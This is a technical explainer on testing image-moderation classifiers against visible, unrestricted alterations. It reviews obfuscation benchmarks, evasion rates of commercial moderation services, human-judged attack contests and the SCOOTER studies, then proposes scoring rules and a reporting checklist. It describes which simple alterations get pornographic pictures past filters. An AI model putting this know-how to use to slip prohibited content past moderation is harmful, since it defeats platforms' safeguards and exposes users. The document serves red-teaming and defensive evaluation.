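### Training on known obfuscations

A platform that knows how people alter pictures can train its classifier on pictures altered in those ways. Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes on all 19 permitted obfuscations, with unaltered pictures making up half of the data. The largest, ResNet200, classified at least 83.5% of pictures correctly under each of the 19, but scored only 6.6% on the three held-out obfuscations together.

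This is far below the vision transformer's 61.9% and no better than Inception-ResNet V2's 8.4%, although neither model's training included obfuscated pictures. The comparison is a little unfair to the ResNets because the researchers trained them on smaller crops, which lowers accuracy. Even so, using a stronger general model improved resistance to unfamiliar obfuscations far more than training an older model on familiar ones.

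Training on obfuscated pictures helped most when the held-out obfuscation resembled one used in training. Adding obfuscations one at a time improved accuracy in occasional jumps rather than steadily. Two obfuscations did not always help each other equally. Training on pictures placed on top of other photographs raised accuracy by more than 30 points on pictures placed over a blurred copy of themselves, while the reverse gave less than 10 points. Training algorithms that use the type of obfuscation applied to each picture brought no significant improvement.

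Stimberg and colleagues had more success with their own vision transformer. It did well on the held-out obfuscations even without training on obfuscated pictures. Adding such pictures to the training data improved its results on the pattern and the triangles, but not on pictures placed inside a photograph. It also scored above 90% on each of the 19 known obfuscations. They take this as evidence that nearly all the pictures keep their labels, but a trained network may detect traces that people can't see, so its scores can't replace asking people to label the pictures.

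Unlike adversarial training, training on obfuscations didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and if anything raised it slightly, so a platform has little reason not to do it. But a classifier's accuracy on obfuscations it was trained on barely predicts its accuracy on the next one uploaders try.

### Adversarial training against visible obfuscation

In the experiment most relevant to norm-bounded testing, Stimberg and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255. This reduced its robustness to the held-out obfuscations. Training on obfuscations gave no protection against norm-bounded attacks.

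When the training data included no obfuscated pictures, adversarial training improved accuracy on none of the three held-out obfuscations, but significantly improved it on seven of the other 19, including icons and text laid over the picture. Hardening against small changes can therefore help against some visible alterations, but a norm-bounded score does not indicate which ones.

The same budget tripled the score on unseen attacks in the results of Kang and colleagues, but they tested a different kind of attack. They computed each one to fool the particular classifier, and an undefended classifier has so little resistance to computed changes that almost any hardening helps. The obfuscations in the Google benchmark are the same for every classifier, and many hide or rearrange much of the picture, so being insensitive to small pixel changes probably doesn't help much against them.

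A classifier also doesn't need norm-bounded robustness to do well on a fixed list of obfuscations. The vision transformer that scored 61.9% had no adversarial training, and PGD would presumably fool it on nearly every picture. Perceptual adversarial training carries over to more kinds of small change than norm-bounded training does, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test it on obfuscations like these.

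### How far the benchmark applies to moderation

ImageNet objects stand in for policy violations, but they are often easier to preserve. A dog that fills half the frame is still recognizable under a heavy pattern that could make the card in the teapot advertisement unreadable. A platform would have to reset the obfuscation strengths for its own content. It would also have to write its own software because Stimberg and colleagues released the altered pictures but withheld the code that makes them to limit misuse.

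The benchmark's obfuscations don't adapt to the classifier. Real uploaders can keep whichever alteration gets through, and some can optimise one against the classifier. Kang and colleagues found that randomly drawn fog and snow had little effect on a classifier, while optimised versions made it misclassify images with high confidence. The benchmark scores therefore probably overestimate resistance to a determined attacker.

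The scoring also differs from what a moderation team needs, because it counts mistaking one banned category for another as an error. Obfuscation can make a classifier favour a particular wrong answer. One ResNet-50 misclassified many texture-repainted pictures as elephants, probably because some of the textures were grey like elephant skin. If elephants were banned, it would wrongly flag harmless pictures with such a texture, and the benchmark doesn't measure these false positives separately.

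Flagging more readily would catch more obfuscated violations. CLIP's score rose to 87.6% when any of its top five guesses could count as correct. But with only 16 categories, a platform that acted on all five guesses would flag a huge number of harmless pictures.

The models also date from 2022 or earlier. Newer and larger ones would probably score higher, because results improved strongly with size and general accuracy, but that is an extrapolation.

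### Commercial moderation services in 2026

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested three services that platforms can buy or use free of charge: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's moderation classifier. They applied seven simple alterations, including blur, noise and fixed colour changes, none of which required knowledge of the service. The study used about 600,000 queries.

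They started with 1,000 pornographic pictures and counted only those that a service flagged before any alteration. The success rate of an alteration T is the share of these that the service then passed:

$$\text{success rate}(T) = \frac{\text{number flagged before } T \text{ and passed after it}}{\text{number flagged before } T}$$

Testers can make blur and noise as strong as they like, so the researchers limited them with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. The noise column in the table shows results for one kind of noise, with an MS-SSIM of at least 0.6. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many pictures the service flagged both before and after the noise was added.

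| Service | Flagged before, out of 1,000 | Success rate of three colour changes | Success rate of noise | Flagged before and after noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 1.8% to 44.0% | 45.5% | 524 |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 0.8% to 6.3% | 31.7% | 673 |
| OpenAI | 912 | 1.3% to 8.1% | 30.4% | 635 |

The noise succeeded slightly less often against OpenAI's classifier than against Google's, so OpenAI's would rank higher on success rate alone. But Google's caught more of the noisy pictures because it had missed fewer before the noise was added. The comparison also depends on the researchers' thresholds. They counted any label from Amazon as a flag, but required Google's service to rate a violation as at least "likely".

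Alecci and colleagues then tested OpenAI's classifier on pictures from UnsafeBench and on memes. The three colour changes succeeded on 16% to 35% of the flagged pictures from three UnsafeBench categories (sexual content, violence and self-harm) and on 14% to 21% of the flagged memes. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures evaded the classifier most often, averaged over all the alterations.

These higher rates are harder to interpret. The starting labels were the classifier's own decisions, so some of the flagged pictures may have been harmless. If an alteration makes the classifier pass a harmless picture, the alteration has corrected a mistake. Pictures that barely exceed the threshold also fall below it easily. The meme collection is about hate, but OpenAI's classifier doesn't check images for hate, so it must have flagged those memes for some other reason. The result therefore doesn't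 measure how well the classifier detects hateful memes.

The study relied on MS-SSIM to decide whether enough of the picture survived, though human judges would have settled some of these questions. With no similarity limit, one kind of noise eventually got every flagged pornographic picture past OpenAI's classifier. Some of those pictures may have shown little but noise, so the 100% is not a meaningful evasion rate. The rates in the table could also be too low, because an uploader could try several alterations and settings, while the study scored each alteration separately and, for noise and blur, used only the strongest setting within the limit.

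Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on large general models doesn't by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this conclusion but can't show whether the newer design is more robust than the older one, because Amazon and Google disclose too little about how their services work. OpenAI's classifier is based on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the study also provides little evidence about current vision-language models that moderate from a written policy.

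The study didn't test any computed norm-bounded attacks, so it can't show whether the services that best resist small changes also best resist visible ones. A platform could find out for its own classifiers by running both kinds of attack on the same prohibited pictures and comparing how the classifiers rank on each.

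## How to score attacks that have no distance limit

A tester who tries visible alterations on a classifier needs a rule for what counts as a success, and the usual measure, the fooling rate, doesn't supply one. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines the fooling rate as the percentage of attacked images that the model gets wrong. This works inside a small norm ball, but without a distance limit an attacker could score 100% by painting every image black.

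An automated search looks only for inputs that change the classifier's answer, so it can destroy the content by accident. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports this problem in an attack that altered texts to fool misinformation classifiers. The attack worked well by automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they read had kept their meaning. Another 63% meant something else, and 30% were nonsense.

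### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that replaces the distance limit with human judges. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker may submit any picture, and wins if every judge agrees that it plainly shows a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", or the other way round. Brown and colleagues call this a confident mistake, and a single one is enough to break the defence.

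At least three judges rate whether each picture contains a bird, and then whether it contains a bicycle, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". A judge who answers "definitely" must also be confident that no other judge will say the opposite, which should help expose borderline pictures. The picture counts only if all the judges give a definite yes for one object and a definite no for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or covered, and it can't be a drawing, toy or sculpture.

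The rules let a classifier abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and require it to get the rest right, which stops defenders from submitting one that always abstains. Attackers receive the code and the trained model. The organisers publish new attacks every week, and defenders can appeal if they find a picture ambiguous. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days, after the organisers recheck every picture that the judges rejected.

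A moderation team couldn't use these rules unchanged. They would exclude a teapot with a sticker over its spout and a drawing of a teapot, though the platform may ban both. The rules also let the classifier abstain on every attacked picture without penalty, but on a platform somebody has to review each picture the classifier can't decide.

The contest itself seems never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up to make sure that defenders could beat three fixed attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% against all three, according to the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The classifier was allowed to abstain on a fifth of the pictures. In April 2020, the organisers said they were verifying that entry and preparing the full contest, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial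 Examples Challenge*. Nobody has changed the repository since 17 September 2020, judging by Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a record updated in December 2025. So nobody knows how long a defence would have lasted against people free to submit any picture of a bird or bicycle.

### A contest that reached the judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that eventually used human scoring. Around a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers chosen by the organisers. In the first two rounds, a formula ranked the teams by multiplying their success rate by two automatic measures of the pictures. The organisers included one of these measures, LPIPS, to stop teams from simply submitting other pictures from the internet. That restriction makes sense for a harasser who needs to post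 a particular photograph, but not for a content troll, who could use a picture from the internet.

In the final round, five people compared each successful picture with its original. If most of them thought the content had changed, the picture scored zero. Otherwise it scored up to 1, depending on their average rating of its quality. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points.

The human scores changed the order considerably. The team GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the final top five in both earlier rounds (46% and 76%), but it came second because most of its pictures still looked good. The team with the highest success rate in the first round, 95%, came fourth. Although the contest was unrestricted, the winners limited their changes by the infinity norm. They tried budgets from 4 to 64 levels and kept the smallest that seemed likely to work.

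A moderation team shouldn't copy the quality score, because a classifier that misses an ugly, blurred picture that still breaks the rule has failed as much as one that misses a beautiful picture.

### SCOOTER's definition and participants

Papers on unrestricted attacks often say that people can't see the changes. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to test that claim. They start from an original image x with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and an altered image x′ made without a p-norm limit on the pixels. They count x′ as an unrestricted adversarial example if:

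1. people most often give x′ the same label as x
2. the model gives x′ a different label
3. people rate x′ about as real as the original images.

In symbols, the third condition is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

where R_H is a person's rating of how modified an image looks and Δ is the difference that the tester will tolerate. The starting condition matters too. It stops attackers from taking credit for pictures that the model already got wrong, or for pictures that show two objects and so have two right answers.

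This meaning of "unrestricted" is narrower than Brown and colleagues' definition, which would allow an obviously edited picture of a bird. Akhtar and colleagues use the word for attacks that replace a picture with a generated one that means the same to people, and they note that usage varies. Success rates measured under different definitions can't be compared.

The rating study in SCOOTER covers only the third condition. Fazlija and colleagues recruit participants through Prolific, a paid-research site. Participants first identify digits in five colour-vision images, and one mistake rules them out. They then read what counts as a modification and pick out the modified picture in each of six pairs, with one mistake allowed. In the main task they see 106 pictures one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted photographs,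 and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers discard the answers of anyone who fails two of these checks.

These checks remove many people. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 produced usable answers. Many of those who failed the colour test had never chosen "I don't see a digit", which suggests they weren't paying attention.

Participants rate each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with 0 for unsure. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish mild suspicion from certainty.

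### Why finding no difference doesn't show sameness

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between ratings of real and attacked pictures, the attack may be invisible, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the two sets look the same.

The tester first chooses a margin, which is 0.2 rating points in SCOOTER. The data must then rule out two possibilities: that real pictures score more than 0.2 higher on average, and that attacked pictures do. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Two invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

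| Study | Difference in mean rating | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.71 | No difference found | Sameness not shown |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Difference found | Same within the margin |

The small study can't rule out a difference of 0.7, so it provides very little evidence about whether the attack is visible. The large study detects a difference, but it is too small to matter.

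Fazlija and colleagues chose their margin by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. The groups' average ratings of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 either way. This range shows how much ratings fluctuate by chance, but not how large a difference would matter to an attacker or a platform. A study with results closer to the margin would need a better reason for choosing it.

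### What people saw

In the main study, 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and the same number to attacked ones. The study covered six attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Difference |
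| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that people can see a change, but the smallest difference is more than five times the margin, so there is little doubt that they can. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, a variant of the method that won the 2021 contest. Its pictures also scored about 1.0 below the real ones, and it fooled the classifier on only 108 of 2,966 photographs.

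AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real photographs. Participants in those two studies rated them lower and took about 23 minutes on average, instead of 18 or 19. A tester who looked only at the ratings of attacked pictures would miss this effect.

The attacks that fooled the classifier more often did not look more real to people. NCF had the highest success rate against the classifier and the lowest rating from people, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the highest rating. Ranking the six attacks by success rate and by visibility gives a correlation of 0.83, so the more successful attacks tended to be easier to see, though six attacks are too few to establish a pattern. Fazlija and colleagues also counted how many of four other classifiers each picture fooled. That count had almost no relation to how real the picture looked to people, with correlations between −0.16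 and 0.08.

### Replacing the judges with software

One SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293). Rating up to 2,966 pictures with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would have cost about $4.90. Fazlija and colleagues therefore gave the model much the same instructions as the human participants and compared their answers.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. It recognised 89% to 95% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. People also found AdvPP's pictures the hardest to recognise as modified, and these hard cases are where a tester most needs a reliable judge. Newer models may well do better, but a vision-language model used as a judge may share the classifier's weaknesses.

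Automatic quality measures did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, which put AdvPP second to last and NCF first, although people had found NCF's pictures the most obviously modified. This result weakens claims such as the one in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), which calls its attack "perceptually stealthier" than an earlier one because it scored better on LPIPS, SSIM and a measure that compares whole collections of pictures.

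TOPIQ, which compares an altered picture with its original, was the best measure for single pictures. Its correlation with people's ratings reached 0.46 for the SemAdv attack but was slightly negative for cAdv. A tester can't know in advance which of these a new attack will resemble.

### Two very different scores for cAdv

The cAdv attack recolours parts of a picture by giving misleading hints to a program that colours black-and-white photographs. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and reported that it was nearly invisible. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an attacked picture and an unaltered one for three seconds and chose which was realistic. They chose the attacked picture 47.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The version that Fazlija and colleagues used had scored 47.3% in that test, but in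 SCOOTER it averaged −1.674, not far from "definitely modified".

The classifier under attack is part of the explanation. Bhattad and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time. The adversarially trained network in SCOOTER was much harder to fool, so the attack probably had to make bigger changes.

The tasks were also very different. SCOOTER participants could look for as long as they liked, and the instructions had told them that unnatural colours were a sign of modification. The earlier task was quick and apparently not very sensitive. Suppose workers spot the altered picture with probability d and otherwise guess. They then choose it with probability

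$$\frac{1-d}{2}$$

so a score of 0.473 means that they spotted it about 5% of the time. In the same study, much cruder noise, which changed some values by about 88 levels out of 255 on average, scored 0.332. By this formula, workers spotted even that only a third of the time.

Bhattad and colleagues say that workers also favoured some subjects over others. Workers preferred cAdv's pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time, but its pictures of photocopiers only 30%. Choices based on subject pull the average towards 0.5 even when the editing is visible. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that people can't tell edited pictures from originals, especially without an equivalence test.

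### Asking whether the picture still breaks the rule

SCOOTER is a good way to test attacks whose images must look unmodified, such as false news images. Most moderation tests instead need to measure whether the image still shows the same content. A teapot photograph that NCF has turned bright red and green would get a very poor rating in SCOOTER, but it still shows a teapot, so the evasion is valid if the classifier passes it.

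The judges should see the written rule and decide whether the altered picture breaks it. They shouldn't know how the classifier labeled the picture or which attack made it. Randomly mixing in unaltered pictures, both prohibited and harmless, shows whether the judges are applying the rule properly.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) used a question about content to check exercise pictures it had altered so that AI systems would give wrong answers but students could still do the work. Three people compared 300 altered pictures with their originals, without knowing which was which, and said whether both contained the same information needed to answer the exercise. Of the definite answers, 97.8% were "same", although the average SSIM between altered and original pictures was only 0.58. A moderation team should also report the "unsure" answers, which that percentage leaves out.

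The researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether the alterations made students more likely to pick the wrong answer the attack targeted. They set the margin at 0.05 in advance, and the result fell within it.

### Counting only valid evasions

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 prohibited pictures, and the classifier catches 900. The tester attacks those 900, and the classifier passes 400 of them. The fooling rate is 400/900, or 44%. But judges find that 120 of the 400 no longer break the rule, so only 280 are valid evasions.

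With f(x) = 1 for a flag and r(x) = 1 for a violation, as before, the valid evasion rate over a set of prohibited pictures is

$$\frac{\#\{x : f(x)=1,\; f(x')=0,\; r(x')=1\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=1\}} = \frac{280}{900} \approx 31\%$$

With 900 pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 34%.

The platform may care more about how many prohibited pictures get through in total. The classifier missed 100 of the 1,000 before any attack, so an uploader who alters a picture only when necessary gets 380 through, or 38%. A report should give both figures.

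Some testers exclude ruined examples from the score. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, excludes altered solutions that are no longer valid. This is reasonable for measuring how a model handles valid inputs. In the teapot test, suppose that 100 of the 500 altered pictures the classifier still flagged also no longer broke the rule. Then 680 altered pictures still broke it, and the classifier passed 280 of them, or 41%. This figure measures the classifier's weakness on pictures that still break the rule, while the 31% measures how often the attack achieves its purpose. An attack that ruins most of its pictures can score well on the first measure even though it rarely achieves its purpose.

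### Combining several attacks

Suppose a classifier has 80%, 70% and 60% accuracy under three attacks on the same prohibited pictures, counting only valid evasions as errors. These figures don't determine the union accuracy. Out of 100 pictures, the attacks succeed on 20, 30 and 40:

| How the successes overlap | Pictures that at least one attack gets through | Union accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
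| No picture falls to more than one attack | 90 | 10% |
| The attacks succeed independently | About 66 | About 34% |
| The strongest attack gets through every picture that the others do | 40 | 60% |

In general, for accuracies a₁ to a_k, the union accuracy U lies between

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-a_i)\Big) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

The average, 70%, is higher than any possible union accuracy. Testers therefore have to record the result for every picture under every attack, as Stimberg and colleagues did for their three held-out obfuscations. Adding an attack can only lower the union accuracy or leave it unchanged, so two classifiers' scores are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks.

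### When judges disagree

Brown and colleagues wanted a unanimous verdict from at least three judges, while Chen and colleagues used the majority vote of five. The choice makes little difference for clear pictures but can decide the result for borderline ones. The table shows the chance that a picture counts as a violation if each judge decides independently.

| Share of reviewers who would find a violation | All three judges | Majority of three | Majority of five |
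| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 50% |

Requiring the judges to be unanimous makes an evasion hard for the classifier's developers to dispute, but it will undercount evasions. If a single reviewer decides real cases on the platform, the tester could instead give partial credit, so that a picture that two of three judges find prohibited counts as two-thirds of an evasion.

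The report should show how much the valid evasion rate depends on the rule for combining the judges' votes. In the teapot test, a majority of judges might accept 280 evasions as valid, while all the judges accept 230 and at least one accepts 310. The valid evasion rate would then be 31% by majority vote, 26% if the judges must be unanimous, and 34% if one judge is enough.

A measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha is also useful. It is 1 when judges always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In *EST-PRM*, three judges who didn't know which attack they were looking at reached 0.82. A low value may mean that the rule is unclear, in which case hiring more judges won't help much.

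Attackers can exploit disagreement among judges if they get several tries. A picture with a 50% chance of being accepted in one round of judging has an 87.5% chance of being accepted at least once in three independent rounds. The tester should fix the number of candidates per picture before judging starts.

### Attempts, effort and adaptation

A valid evasion rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) allowed up to 1,000 queries per picture. If the attack still failed, the organisers substituted a worst-case result, so attackers gained nothing by leaving out difficult pictures. A moderation team could report the rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

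Queries are only part of the effort an attack takes. ACA needs about two and a half minutes per picture, or about 124 hours on a graphics processor for the 2,966 photographs in SCOOTER. A report should also give the computing time, the human time and any special skill that the attack needed.

Attackers should also be free to adapt to the classifier, because testing against a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. Brown and colleagues showed this with a trivial defence that adds random noise to each picture and returns only 0 or 1 instead of a graded score. It completely stopped both norm-bounded attacks in their warm-up without solving the underlying problem. One attack relies on the boundary between the labels staying still and the other on small changes in the score, and the defence interfered with both.

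The SCOOTER results show how much a test can overestimate robustness when it reuses altered pictures from an earlier test. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified about 95% of the SemAdv pictures that had fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though the ordinary model has almost no resistance to attacks designed for it.

### Altered pictures that break no rule

A classifier could reduce its valid evasion rate to zero by flagging every picture with a sticker, border or filter, but many people add these for fun. The tester should therefore apply the same alterations to harmless pictures and count how many the classifier flags.

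Suppose one classifier has a valid evasion rate of 31% and flags 2% of altered harmless pictures, while another has an evasion rate of 10% and flags 20%. If people post 20,000 harmless pictures with stickers or filters in a day, the first wrongly flags 400 and the second 4,000. Whether the extra violations caught justify the 3,600 extra wrong flags depends on what happens to flagged pictures, since sending a picture to a reviewer does less harm than deleting it.

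The threshold must be the same in both parts of the test. Otherwise a developer could report evasions at a strict setting and wrongful flags at a lenient one, even though no single setting would achieve both results.

### Harmless stand-ins and the people who judge

Harmless pictures of things like birds, bicycles and teapots work well in place of prohibited ones for developing an attack, checking the software and training judges. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so outside testers have little choice but to use stand-ins for that category.

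A stand-in should resemble the real rule as well as the picture. If the policy depends on written text or on the relation between two people, a test with single objects will miss alterations that affect those details. "Teapot offered for sale" is a better stand-in than "teapot" for a ban on selling something. Before relying on the results, a platform could have trained staff run a small test on real violations and check whether the classifiers rank in the same order as they do on the stand-in.

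People have to look at real violations to judge them. In the teapot test, three judges for each of the 400 passed pictures would make 1,200 viewings. If the judges instead see a random 100 and find that 30 no longer break the rule, the estimate is still 280 valid evasions, but sampling adds an uncertainty of about three or four percentage points to the 31%. That takes 300 viewings, which is probably worth the added uncertainty when the pictures are disturbing.

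Fazlija and colleagues warned participants about disturbing content even though the pictures came from ImageNet. They also let participants withdraw at any time and paid those who failed the checks for their time. People who judge real violations need at least these protections, and preferably training, short sessions and access to support. Blurring the pictures or showing them in greyscale may make the work easier to bear, but it can also hide the details that determine whether a picture breaks the rule, so judges need a way to see the original.

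### Reporting checklist

A report on an attack without a distance limit should state:

1. the rule under test, the classifier's version, its threshold and, for a vision-language model, the prompt
2. what the attacker knew, which starting pictures and alterations the test allowed, and whether the result had to look unmodified
3. how many prohibited pictures the classifier caught and missed before the attack
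4. how many altered pictures it passed, how many of those the judges rejected, and the valid evasion rate with its denominator and confidence interval
5. the accuracy under each attack and the union accuracy, with results for each picture where the tester can share them safely
6. the exact question for the judges, the background information they had, and what they did and didn't know about each picture
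7. the number of judges, their agreement, the share of "unsure" answers, and the result under a stricter and a looser rule for combining their answers
8. how the judges did on unaltered prohibited and harmless pictures
9. the limits on queries, computing time, human effort and candidates per picture, with results at several limits
10. whether the attacker designed the attack for this classifier or reused older pictures
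11. how often the classifier flagged harmless pictures, both unaltered and with the same alterations, at the same threshold
12. any stand-in for the prohibited content, and the evidence that results on it carry over
13. for any claim that people can't see the change, the equivalence test, its margin and the reason for that margin
14. how many disturbing pictures each judge saw and what protection the judges had.
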